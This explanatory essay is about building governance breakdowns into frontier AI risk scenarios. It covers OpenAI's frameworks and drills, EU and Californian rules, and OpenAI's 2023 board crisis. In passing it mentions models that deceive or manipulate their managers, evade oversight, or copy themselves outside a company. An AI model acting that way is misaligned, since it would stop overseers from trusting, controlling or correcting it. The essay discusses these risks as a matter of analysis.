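# Including governance and organizational failures in frontier AI developers' risk scenarios

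## What it means to put a governance breakdown in a scenario

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before a developer releases a model, its staff try to work out how the model could contribute to a catastrophe. One way is to write scenarios, which describe step by step how a future event could unfold. Most scenarios begin with the model or with an outsider: a terrorist uses the model to design a pathogen, thieves copy it, or it escapes the people supervising it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) likewise found that many developers' safety frameworks, the policies that set out how they will manage catastrophic risk, concentrate on what models can do and how they tend to behave.

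A governance breakdown is a state in which the people or bodies meant to stop an unsafe decision cannot, do not or will not stop it. For example, a company's chief executive may overrule the people who tested the model, or those people may have left. Such a breakdown fits the standard definition of a risk source in risk management, which is anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination. Ziosi and colleagues give "ambiguous decision authority" as an example of a risk source, alongside poor data.

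*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgments, treats governance failure more broadly, to include failures by governments, and describes it as a direct cause of racing and unsafe deployment. One expert wrote that developers are vulnerable to it because they stand to gain trillions of dollars from AI that might also cause human extinction, after which nobody could hold them liable. Another objected that those who govern are responsible for such failures and so cannot be vulnerable to them. A scenario writer can accept both remarks, since the people harmed by a failure are often not the ones who caused it.

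### Four terms

Scenario analysis means describing step by step how a future event could unfold, to find risks and test defences. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls for a plausible first event, the steps from there to the harm, and the logical links between the steps. For example, a developer might suppose someone has stolen its newest model on a Friday night, then ask who notices, who they call and what the thief can do by Monday.

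A reverse stress test starts from a ruinous outcome and works back to what could cause it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) phrases the question as "what scenario breaks us", and the test is most useful where nobody can list the dangerous scenarios in advance. A developer could assume that its model has already helped to kill thousands of people and ask what must have gone wrong inside the company for the model to be on sale. The method comes from finance, where the starting outcome is usually the firm's own ruin or a heavy loss. An AI developer could do great harm to others and stay solvent, so it has to choose the outcome with more care. The test does not need mathematics. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) describes a range from written narratives to full models.

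A safeguard is any person, rule, committee or technical measure meant to prevent or limit harm. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents is a safeguard, and so is an employee with the authority to postpone a launch.

A common cause is one event or condition that weakens several safeguards at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two reviewers each miss a dangerous flaw in one launch out of ten. If their misses are independent, both miss it in one launch out of a hundred. Now suppose that one launch in five is rushed. In a rushed launch each reviewer misses the flaw 40% of the time, and in a calm one 2.5% of the time. Each still misses one in ten on average, but the chance that both do is

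0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.025² = 0.0325,

or more than three times the earlier figure. Touzet and colleagues note that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies of this sort. Governance breakdowns produce them easily, because the same few leaders may set the launch date, fix the testers' budget and appoint the reviewers.

### Who takes part in a release decision

A release decision is the decision to make a model available to the public or inside the company. The details vary, but testers usually start by measuring what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. An advisory group of senior staff reads their reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides. The board of directors may review the decision and in some companies can reverse it. Outside evaluators may also test the model, usually on terms that the company sets. OpenAI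 has named its advisory group and board committee and put their powers in writing, while other companies specify less of this.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies. Ten earned at least half marks for saying how the company decides whether to go ahead. The frameworks were much weaker on who can stop the person deciding. Nine companies scored 10% or less on having a board committee that oversees risk, and all twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. The scores measure written commitments, so a company's practice may be better or worse. Even less is known about releases inside a company. Ziosi and colleagues report that other researchers suspect many developers have no internal procedure for governing them.

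Assigning someone to an oversight role does not by itself create a safeguard. Risk managers in finance speak of "effective challenge", which, according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*, requires a challenger with enough competence to spot a flaw, some incentive to look for one, and the influence to get it dealt with. A tester who understands a bad result and wants to report it is still not a safeguard if the chief executive can ignore the report.

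Real events and published proposals supply four kinds of breakdown, and the same test helps to tell them apart:

- Leaders override safety staff, the employees who test models for danger, advise on release or research how to make models safe. The staff keep their competence and lose their influence.
- Key people leave. Where a safeguard relies on a few individuals (a key-person dependency), the competence goes with them.
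- Rivals' progress creates race pressure, and everyone in the building has less incentive to find a reason for delay.
- The leadership is compromised: someone with power over the model serves a hidden interest, whether through bribery, coercion or private ambition, and turns the company's authority to that end.

They run into one another in practice. A rival's launch may lead an executive to override a tester, who then resigns.

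### One test result, three scenarios

A governance breakdown can enter a scenario at different points, and where it enters changes what the company learns. In a hypothetical case, a test indicates a week before launch that a new model gives a novice real help in making a dangerous pathogen, exceeding the company's own limit.

In one version of the scenario, the governance breakdown triggers the harm. The testers report the result correctly and the advisory group recommends a delay, but the chief executive, who has promised investors a launch date, declares the test unreliable and signs the release. Every technical step worked, so better tests would not have helped. The company has to ask whether anyone can overrule its chief executive within a week.

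The breakdown can also be a starting condition that makes a technical failure worse. Suppose the filter meant to block such requests has a fault, and the two people who designed the biology test left in the spring. The remaining testers see the alarming score but cannot tell whether it reflects the model or an error in the test. They report the result to management as "inconclusive", nobody checks the filter, and the launch goes ahead without anyone being overruled. The company made its mistake months earlier, when it left the two posts unfilled.

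The breakdown can also come last, as a failed response. The chief executive accepts the result and postpones the launch. But a dozen early customers have had the model for two weeks, and nobody has decided who can cut them off. The sales team waits for the lawyers, who are waiting for the security team. By the time someone acts, one customer's account has leaked. A rehearsal would probably have exposed this gap, but it would do little to stop a chief executive determined to launch.

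To make cases comparable, a writer can reduce each to a scenario outline of five items. The second version of the invented event gives this:

| Item | What it records | The invented event |
|---|---|---|
| Starting condition | What was already true of the company | Both designers of the biology test have left, and nobody has replaced them |
| Trigger | The event that sets the sequence going | An alarming score arrives a week before launch |
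| Safeguard lost | The person, rule, body or measure that no longer works | Expert reading of the test result |
| Early signs | What someone could have noticed beforehand | Vacant posts; reports that only one person checks |
| Question for the company | What managers should be able to answer now | Who else can interpret this test, and does the launch wait until they have? |

### An early proposal to AI companies

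Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed methods from other industries and proposed ten of them to companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AI that does as well as people at a wide variety of mental tasks). They wrote that the methods would be obvious to any professional risk manager and would not be sufficient for catastrophic risks from AI.

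Koessler and Schuett started from IEC 31010, an international standard that catalogues risk assessment techniques, and added methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, for a total of more than a hundred. Then they discarded those that cover only business losses, neglect rare disasters, deal with hardware reliability, or aim to make people perform routine tasks reliably. They excluded the last group because they reasoned that no employee of an AI company yet had a routine task that could lead to catastrophe if done badly. They advised companies to reconsider if that changed, for instance once staff had to oversee a dangerous system. This exclusion matters for governance because a release review that a company repeats for every model is arguably close to such a task. Of the remaining methods, they favoured those that handle interactions between events and bring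 together people with different knowledge.

Koessler and Schuett's version of scenario analysis begins with a few driving forces, meaning the events or trends that matter most, such as technical breakthroughs, regulation and relations between the United States and China. Participants combine these in every consistent way, write a story for each combination, and discuss the risks it creates. For emergencies, Koessler and Schuett proposed starting from a leaked model, a model that has escaped onto the internet, or a test that reveals a model's high awareness of its own situation. If events begin to follow one of the stories, the company can take that as a warning, which is the purpose of the "early signs" in the outline above. Koessler and Schuett conceded that there is little evidence that such scenarios come true, and that the method gives no guidance on which forces to choose. The second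 weakness is more serious for governance, because employees in a workshop are unlikely to pick their own chief executive's judgement as a driving force unless someone asks them to.

The fishbone method instead works backward from an undesired event. Participants write the event at the head of a diagram shaped like a fish skeleton, label the bones with categories of cause, and keep asking "why?" until the answers stop being useful. One common set of categories includes machinery, people, methods, management and money, so participants consider the company's own conduct from the start. If the event is "we released a model that had failed its test", the management bone might list "the chief executive could set the result aside alone" and, as the reason for that, "our policy allows exceptions without a second signature". The money bone might lead to a funding round that depended on the launch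 date.

The diagram can only show causes that run in one direction. Koessler and Schuett warned that it does not suit competitive dynamics, where two companies each hurry because the other is hurrying. For such loops they recommended causal mapping, in which a group draws events and the arrows between them. They also recommended the bow tie, a diagram that shows an event's causes and consequences together with the safeguards against each. Its fuller versions list the conditions that could make a safeguard fail, and the resignation of the head of testing would fit naturally in that list.

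Koessler and Schuett partly treated company failures as causes of risk. They told companies to cover human and organisational factors, as aviation had learned to do, and they listed competition that leads companies to cut corners as an important source of catastrophic risk. They added that a company expecting financial trouble may be tempted to reduce its safety work. But they did not work through an example in which a board or chief executive makes a bad decision. They did apply system-theoretic process analysis, a method that counts managers among the controls on a system, but the managers in that example fail because the model has deceived or manipulated them, so it does not cover an executive who understands the danger and launches the model anyway.

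### What later frameworks added

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) makes governance one of four parts of risk management, alongside identifying, analysing and treating risks. It recommends that a named senior manager own each risk. A separate executive, often called a chief risk officer, should run the process and challenge the risk owners, but not make the risky decisions. The board should oversee both, and auditors who are not subject to the teams' peer pressure should check whether the arrangements work. The framework also calls for protected ways to raise concerns and for public disclosure. Developers should do most of the preparation before the final training run, when there is less pressure to meet a release deadline.

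Campos and colleagues describe one failure that can happen without anyone intending harm. Managers at each level have an incentive to pass good news upward, so the leadership may receive only a small fraction of what it needs to know about risk. That would make a realistic starting condition for a scenario. Yet the scenarios they ask for run from a model's capabilities or tendencies to harm in the world, and treat governance as the system that is supposed to respond rather than as part of the scenario.

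When Stelling and colleagues measured the twelve companies against criteria drawn from this framework, the median score for governance was 20%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 75%, a wider gap than in any other part of risk management. One reason they suggest is that banking, aviation and nuclear power have long used board risk committees and internal audit, so developers would mostly have to adopt existing practices. A few had begun to do so. Nvidia, for example, promises regular safety drills in its framework, which are directly relevant to the failed response.

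Ziosi and colleagues left risk governance out of their survey to keep its scope manageable. They do report that risk management standards require a company to consider how well its controls work, including that they might fail, and they define a control as any measure that maintains or modifies risk. A board's power to reverse a release is a control under that definition, and so is a filter. A developer that counts board review among its protections therefore has the same reason to write down how the review could fail as it does for a filter.

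## What developers' published scenarios assume about themselves

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, is a policy for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release or develop further. It ends with two example scenarios, which follow a worrying test result from the people who found it up to the board of directors. Because the scenarios describe the company's decision-makers as well as its model, they show what a developer may take for granted about itself. Nobody in them disagrees with anybody else, even though OpenAI's board had tried and failed to remove the chief executive a month before publication.

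### OpenAI's decision chain

The 2023 framework gave four parties a role:

- The Preparedness team tested models, forecast risks and sent a monthly report to the other three.
- The Safety Advisory Group, with members from across the company, weighed the evidence and recommended what to do.
- The leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate, made the decision.
- The board received the documents without having to ask for them, and could reverse a decision or order a different one.

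The team graded each model low, medium, high or critical for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing one only if that risk was high or lower.

The advisory group had limited independence. OpenAI's leadership appointed its members and chair after consulting the board, and could make decisions without the group. OpenAI specified that the group could not "filibuster". The group was supposed to disrupt the company's work as little as safety allowed and to treat a pause as a last resort. A member who wanted to stop a launch therefore had to persuade the chief executive or hope that the board would intervene.

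### Two scenarios in which everyone agrees

In the first scenario, the Preparedness team raises a newly trained model's persuasion risk rating to high in its monthly report. OpenAI (2023) defined that level as the ability to persuade people about as well as "a country-wide change agent", which could dramatically affect elections. The chair of the advisory group accepts the evidence. The company cannot release the model until safeguards bring the risk down to medium, and must protect it from thieves, who would probably include foreign disinformation groups. The team and the advisory group agree on a plan for the safeguards. The leadership approves the new rating and the plan, and the board does not overrule the decision. Further tests show that the safeguards work, an outside auditor confirms this, and the company approves the release.

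In the second, faster-moving scenario, the Preparedness team discovers a much better way of prompting models, revises its estimates, and forecasts that a model that has not finished training will reach "critical" cyber risk within six months. It requests the fast-track procedure for urgent risks. The advisory group and the chief executive agree with the evidence. The company stops developing the model until safeguards can keep the risk at "high", and the chief executive approves the group's plan for doing so. The board again does not overrule the decision. An outside audit confirms the result before development resumes.

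The audit is the only step in either scenario that OpenAI expected might go wrong, since it depended on finding "qualified and effective auditors". The company expressed no such doubt about its own people. In fairness, it wrote the scenarios to illustrate a new procedure, and a first illustration normally shows the procedure working. To find out how the procedure would hold up under strain, a scenario writer can change one assumption at a time:

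| Step in OpenAI's scenarios | What it takes for granted | A version in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The Preparedness team reports a higher risk | The team has the staff and time to notice | Half the team is helping with another launch, and the report is a month late |
| The advisory group accepts the evidence | Its members want to know the answer | A newly appointed chair keeps asking for one more round of tests |
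| The chief executive agrees | The cost of stopping is bearable | The company has promised the model to its largest customer by Friday |
| The board does not overrule | The board has nothing to correct | The board would have objected, but it learns of the decision after the release |
| An outside auditor confirms the safeguards | A qualified auditor is available | The only qualified auditor hopes for more work from the company |

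The chief executive in the third row would not have to break the rule against releasing a high-risk model. Under the 2023 framework, the leadership also made the final decision on changes to a model's grade, so it could reject the evidence for "high" and release the model as "medium". The board would receive a record of that decision, but might not read it in time. OpenAI's examples leave out this possibility, which would be worth including in a scenario.

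### The promise of yearly drills

The same document contained a promise that could have covered these variations. The advisory group was to call for safety drills, recommended at least once a year, so that staff could practise responding to a fast-moving emergency. OpenAI wrote that this preparation should include how to "stress-test against the pressures of our business or our culture". The company recognised in 2023 that its own commercial interests could distort a decision about safety. But the drills had to go through the usual decision chain, so the leadership had control over an exercise that might embarrass it, although the board could overrule its decisions.

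Such a drill needs little equipment. The organisers could give the advisory group a realistic report that a model due out on Thursday has crossed the critical threshold. One colleague plays a customer who threatens to cancel a contract, and another plays a journalist asking about a rival's launch. The organisers note how soon someone suggests regrading the model, who objects, and whether anyone calls the board. The chief executive has to take part, because a stand-in would reveal little about how the chief executive behaves.

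The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, lists a decision to "deprioritize safety drills" in its change log and does not mention drills elsewhere. OpenAI explained that it was shifting to a more durable approach of continuously red-teaming its safeguards (attacking them to find weaknesses) and assessing how well they worked. Neither this version nor the governance framework that OpenAI added in 2026 records whether a drill ever took place.

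The explanation is reasonable for technical safeguards. A company learns more about a filter from weekly attacks by testers than from a yearly discussion. The tests that OpenAI listed in 2025 cover filters, monitoring, restrictions on what a model can reach, security controls, and how quickly people review alerts. None of them puts the people who decide on releases under pressure from a launch date or an angry investor. Red-teaming replaced the technical part of the drills, but nothing replaced the part about business pressure.

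The second version also has no example scenarios. OpenAI removed persuasion, the subject of the first version's first scenario, from the tracked risks because it decided that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm: thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The decision chain changed less. The leadership still appoints the advisory group and can still decide without it, but the text no longer mentions consulting the board about appointments or names the Preparedness team as a party to the decision.

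Employees can now ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, and they can report suspected breaches of the policy. A scenario could therefore also include an employee who knows the recommendation and sees the launch go ahead despite it.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, now has a Safety and Security Committee on its board that reviews decisions and can ask the company's leadership for reports. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the nonprofit kept total control only in the narrow domain of safety and security when the company restructured, under commitments that state attorneys general obtained. This is a strong safeguard on paper, and a scenario can test whether the committee has the information and time to use its powers.

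### What happened when a model approached the critical level

Part of the second scenario came true in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and on evaluations from the previous few days, whereas the team in the 2023 scenario had six months' warning.

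OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation, and planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold, as it announced in *Path to Astra*.

Outsiders can check that these events resemble the technical half of the scenario. The human half is harder to check because the August announcement omits what the advisory group recommended, whether the chief executive agreed at once, and what the board did. A full record of those discussions would be more useful to a scenario writer than another invented example, even if the company shared it only with a regulator.

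One of OpenAI's assumptions about itself has publicly proved wrong. In April 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any model reached the critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published the same day, also cites a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two weeks later, OpenAI's post on Astra still linked to the 2025 version of the framework.

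A scenario could realistically start with a company that has not finished its rules for a dangerous model when the model arrives. The 2025 framework's answer to this case was to halt further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In August OpenAI paused some activities with Astra, and Constantin reports that it also paused about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and put its largest training run on hold. A scenario could show who decides whether a partial pause is enough while the company is still unsure whether its model has crossed the threshold.

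In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed more demanding rules, under which no frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, could continue without structured safety documents. OpenAI hopes these documents will grow into safety cases, which are organised arguments, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. 卜 describes the process in a Chinese-language account, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A member of another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the team running the training has to answer. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then examine the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The Safety and Security Committee gets access to the documents. If a new problem invalidates the argument, the company carries out a plan to pause all the affected runs.

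The veto is a considerable change from an advisory group that the leadership may bypass. However, it applies to training runs, and OpenAI was reportedly still putting the guidelines into practice. The people who hold the veto also work for the company, so a scenario could begin with the chief executive replacing one of them a week before the review.

### Would losing a safety team undo a safety justification?

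OpenAI had already accepted a similar duty to plan for its own argument failing. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets the European Union's and California's rules for frontier AI. On its release, OpenAI (2026) called the older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so both apply.

The governance framework covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. This restores persuasion as a category, now called harmful manipulation, although OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand. The framework also sets a lower threshold for severe harm than the 2025 document, counting a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

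OpenAI writes that it develops risk scenarios for these categories, but the published text contains no narrative scenario. It lists capability tiers with short examples, such as a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. Fuller scenarios may exist in unpublished documents, because the framework is only a public summary for European purposes. The category that comes closest to governance is loss of control, which OpenAI defines as being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That definition doesn't cover a company that can shut down its model but decides to keep selling it.

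Another provision comes closer to covering the company's own conduct. For each model it approves, OpenAI records why the remaining risk is acceptable and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". Staff departures are foreseeable, but whether losing a safety team counts as such a condition should depend on what the team did.

If the justification for keeping a model on sale relies on human reviewers to catch a customer who is trying to build a weapon, it loses a premise when those reviewers leave and nobody replaces them. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists the performance of human monitoring teams as possible evidence that a safeguard works. Losing the people who tested the model before release has a slower effect. Their results remain valid for a while, but nobody may be able to repeat the tests when customers discover a new way to use the model.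 The company could lose a team that studies the safety of future models without weakening the case for the present one, though it would be worse prepared for the next.

For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises to update its report on a model if something has "materially undermined" the basis for accepting the risk. Its examples include further training that changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that increase risk, and serious incidents. These all concern the model and what people do with it, but they are only examples, so the loss of the reviewers could still qualify. OpenAI also considers every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report, and one permitted reason not to update a report is that the model's capabilities have not materially changed. Those capabilities stay the same if the people monitoring the model resign, so a manager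 in a hurry could rely on that clause and overlook the broader duty.

The question was a practical one in 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed. Three dismissed safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, took their concerns to the company's oversight bodies in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. One of them had co-led the safety cases programme.

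A developer could remove the doubt by writing its staffing into the justification. It might state, for instance, that the argument assumes six qualified reviewers, and that the company will restrict access to the model within a day if fewer than four remain. (The numbers are invented.) The scenario outline would then look like this:

| Item | The reviewers leave after release |
|---|---|
| Starting condition | The safety justification relies on human reviewers, but does not mention how many the company needs |
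| Trigger | A reorganisation moves most of them to other work |
| Safeguard lost | Quick human judgement on alerts about dangerous requests |
| Early signs | Longer queues of alerts; night shifts without a specialist; reviewers asking for transfers |
| Question for the company | How many reviewers can leave before we must restrict the model, and who has to notice? |

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

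The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy named three incidents for which the company would write procedures and hold exercises: a pause in training after a model crosses a capability threshold, a security breach involving the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a severe weakness in a model already in use. All three are practical emergencies in which the company is trying to do the right thing. The pause is the most relevant to governance, because someone has to order it and accept the consequences. An exercise would reveal more if that person hesitated to give the order.

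Another clause in the same version did allow for a person failing. Staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of it, and the policy required a route to the board for complaints about that officer. The clause covers only one official, but it rightly provides for cases where the person who normally receives warnings is the problem. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so a scenario writer should check the current text before relying on either provision.

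Google DeepMind organises its framework around critical capability levels, the points at which a model could contribute to severe harm without further safeguards. It sets these levels by working out how a model could lead to that harm. In the resulting scenarios, as in those of most developers, the model or its user acts and the company responds.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with clear internal triggers for stricter safety requirements and with naming who decides. He objects that the triggers are divided by type of hazard and that the policies implicitly assume prevention will succeed. His examples of events that fall between the categories include a cyberattack that disrupts safety procedures in biology laboratories, and a model that copies itself outside the company but then fails to improve itself.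 OpenAI's more recent overview, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), has a similar structure. It covers research, internal use and public release in turn, with technical defences for each, and then incident response.

Dividing scenarios by hazard or stage is convenient for the specialists who run each defence, but it hides shared causes. If leadership cuts the safety budget by a third, biology tests and cyber monitoring may both get worse, and no single category's scenario would show the combined effect.

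### What the European and Californian rules require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories agree to identify the systemic risks that stem from their most capable models and to develop suitable scenarios for each. They must consider the same four categories of risk that appear in OpenAI's governance framework and look for others. The chapter allows, but does not require, a scenario in which a company's chief executive overrules the testers and a dangerous model reaches the public. A signatory can meet the commitment with scenarios about models and attackers alone.

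The chapter covers governance in a separate commitment. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company that lost its safety team could therefore breach the resource requirement even if its scenarios never mentioned such a loss.

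A further measure is a healthy risk culture. Its signs include leaders who set the right tone, staff who can challenge decisions, and incentives that do not reward excessive risk. Other signs are anonymous surveys in which staff feel able to raise concerns, internal reporting channels that people use, and no retaliation against those who report problems. Each of these could supply the "early signs" in a scenario outline. For example, a company can use surveys to measure whether fewer testers feel safe disagreeing with their managers than a year ago.

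The chapter does not link these measures to the scenarios. A signatory describes in one document how a model could cause harm and in another who is responsible for preventing it, but need not consider how the harm would unfold if those people failed. A regulator could close this gap by also requesting at least one scenario per risk in which a person with assigned responsibility does not do their job.

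Scenarios can draw on how a developer divides responsibility. OpenAI makits Irish subsidiary responsible for compliance with the EU Code, and that subsidiary's board oversees systemic risk for European purposes. A different company in the group is responsible for compliance in California. Material changes to the framework go to the Irish board and to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. A scenario might have one board object to a release hours before launch, after the other has accepted it.

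California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. Among other things, the framework must describe how the developer assesses catastrophic risk, reviews those assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and responds to critical safety incidents, as well as the internal governance practices that ensure these processes are carried out. Developers must consider the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight, but the Act does not require them to consider that an executive might do so, or to provide scenarios in which their governance practices fail.

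SB 53 deals with that possibility mainly through whistleblowers. Developers may not retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks who tell the authorities or certain people inside the company that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, or that the company has broken the Act. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel for reports and share those reports with their officers and directors every quarter, but not with any officer or director whom the report accuses.

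This last rule is a small way to plan for a compromised leader, and it would be easy to rehearse. The organisers submit a mock complaint about the chief executive and track who receives it. If it reaches the chief executive, the company knows the rule isn't working.

The protection would not cover an employee who reported only that OpenAI's chief executive had rejected the advisory group's advice. OpenAI's framework gives the leadership the final decision, so the rejection would not breach it. The employee would need reasonable cause to believe that the release created a specific and substantial danger, which is harder to establish than a breach of procedure. A developer could make such reports easier with a rule that the leadership may not release a model against the advisory group's recommendation without the board's approval. Employees could then recognise and report a breach of that rule.

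### A public registry of scenarios and responses

Under both sets of rules, the companies choose their own scenarios. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority, in which an independent panel with rotating members would choose them instead. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then file standardized plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had committed. The registry would compare the plans, look for gaps and conflicts, and revise the scenarios after drills and real incidents. The scenarios could be public while the plans stayed confidential.

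Mengesha's main concern is coordination between organisations. In a crisis, a cloud provider may wait for the developer to act while the developer waits for the government, and each would respond better if it knew the others' plans. He points to experiments modelled on climate change, in which people stopped contributing to a common defence when they did not know where the dangerous threshold lay. He also expects resistance to publishing triggers, because they restrict managers' discretion and companies gain from keeping their intentions vague. He suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or eligibility for government contracts. Companies could also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

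The registry could cover failures inside a company if the panel chose the right scenarios. In one entry, the advisory group might recommend stopping a launch, but the chief executive refuses and half the board cannot be reached. To answer it, a developer would have to write down who may act, on what authority and how quickly. If nobody has that authority, the developer would discover this while filling in the form, and the registry could reveal the same gap in other companies' plans. The proposal looks promising for failures that nobody intended. It also suits Mengesha's purpose for the registry, since he wants organisations to disclose both the warning level and how they turn a warning into a decision.

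The registry would be less effective against a chief executive who signs a good plan but intends to ignore it. Mengesha recognises that organisations may file responses they cannot or do not intend to carry out. The bond would help only if the authority found out that the trigger had been met. If the trigger is an internal test result, the people who know about it work for the chief executive who ignored it. The registry would therefore need auditors with direct access to test results, or employees willing to use the protections in SB 53.

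Companies might also keep such scenarios out of the library. Mengesha warns that they could try to narrow the range of threats the panel considers, and an entry about a reckless chief executive would be an obvious one to cut. A panel that closely followed his own examples might never write such an entry, because they are about models, attackers and harms to the public. The smallest version of his proposal that he thinks worthwhile needs only a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a body to review the plans, and regular tabletop exercises. OpenAI could volunteer for it and resume the drills it set aside in 2025, with someone outside the company choosing the subject.

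## The failed removal of OpenAI's chief executive, November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023, a month before the company published its first Preparedness Framework. By the following Tuesday the board had agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving. This is the clearest case so far of an AI developer's board using its strongest power and then having to reverse its decision, although the dispute was about Altman rather than a model.

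### From Friday to Tuesday

The board belonged to a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., which controlled the business that built and sold the models. OpenAI had chosen this structure to prevent investors from taking control. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board, and the independent directors held no shares. After several departures, six directors remained: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; and three independent members, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The bylaws allowed a majority of directors to remove any other director without warning or a formal meeting, and Sutskever and the three independents formed a majority.

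On Friday, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which it said hindered the board's work. Altman had heard the news on a video call minutes earlier. The directors appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and wrote that they expected a seamless transition. They also removed Brockman as chair. He and three senior researchers resigned within hours.

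Investors spent Saturday pressing for Altman's return. According to press reports, the board agreed in principle to resign and then let the deadline pass. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He said that he opposed the idea, that the other directors were much more open to it, and that the talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Meanwhile, California Insider reported, citing documents shown in court, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company to house OpenAI's departing staff.

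On Sunday, Altman and Brockman came to the office to negotiate. Murati wanted to rehire them, but the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Dozens of employees announced they would resign.

Microsoft said on Monday that Altman would lead a new AI research team there, and that Brockman and others would join him. The same day, about 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and apologised for his part in the removal.

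The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive without a seat on the board and agreed to an investigation of his conduct. D'Angelo stayed as a director, Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined them. Microsoft still had no vote, but Altman and other insiders asked Nadella about further board candidates. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that he objected to two people with ties to Microsoft's competitors and suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board the following March. He said the board could have ignored him.

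### Why the directors acted

The directors gave little detail at the time, but Toner gave more in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that Altman had not told the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT, had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and had given directors "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at the company. The last claim matters most for a release decision, because directors who don't know which checks exist can't tell whether somebody has skipped one.

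In April 2026 *The New Yorker* described a dossier of about 70 pages that Sutskever and others had compiled for the board from internal messages, documents and photographs. In it they accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, including about safety. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) adds that Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, had written memos about Altman. Sutskever counted 52 pages on Altman, plus a separate memo about Brockman that may explain the difference in length.

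According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Altman testified in May 2026 that he had not been trying to deceive the board. He blamed misunderstandings and criticised how the directors had removed him.

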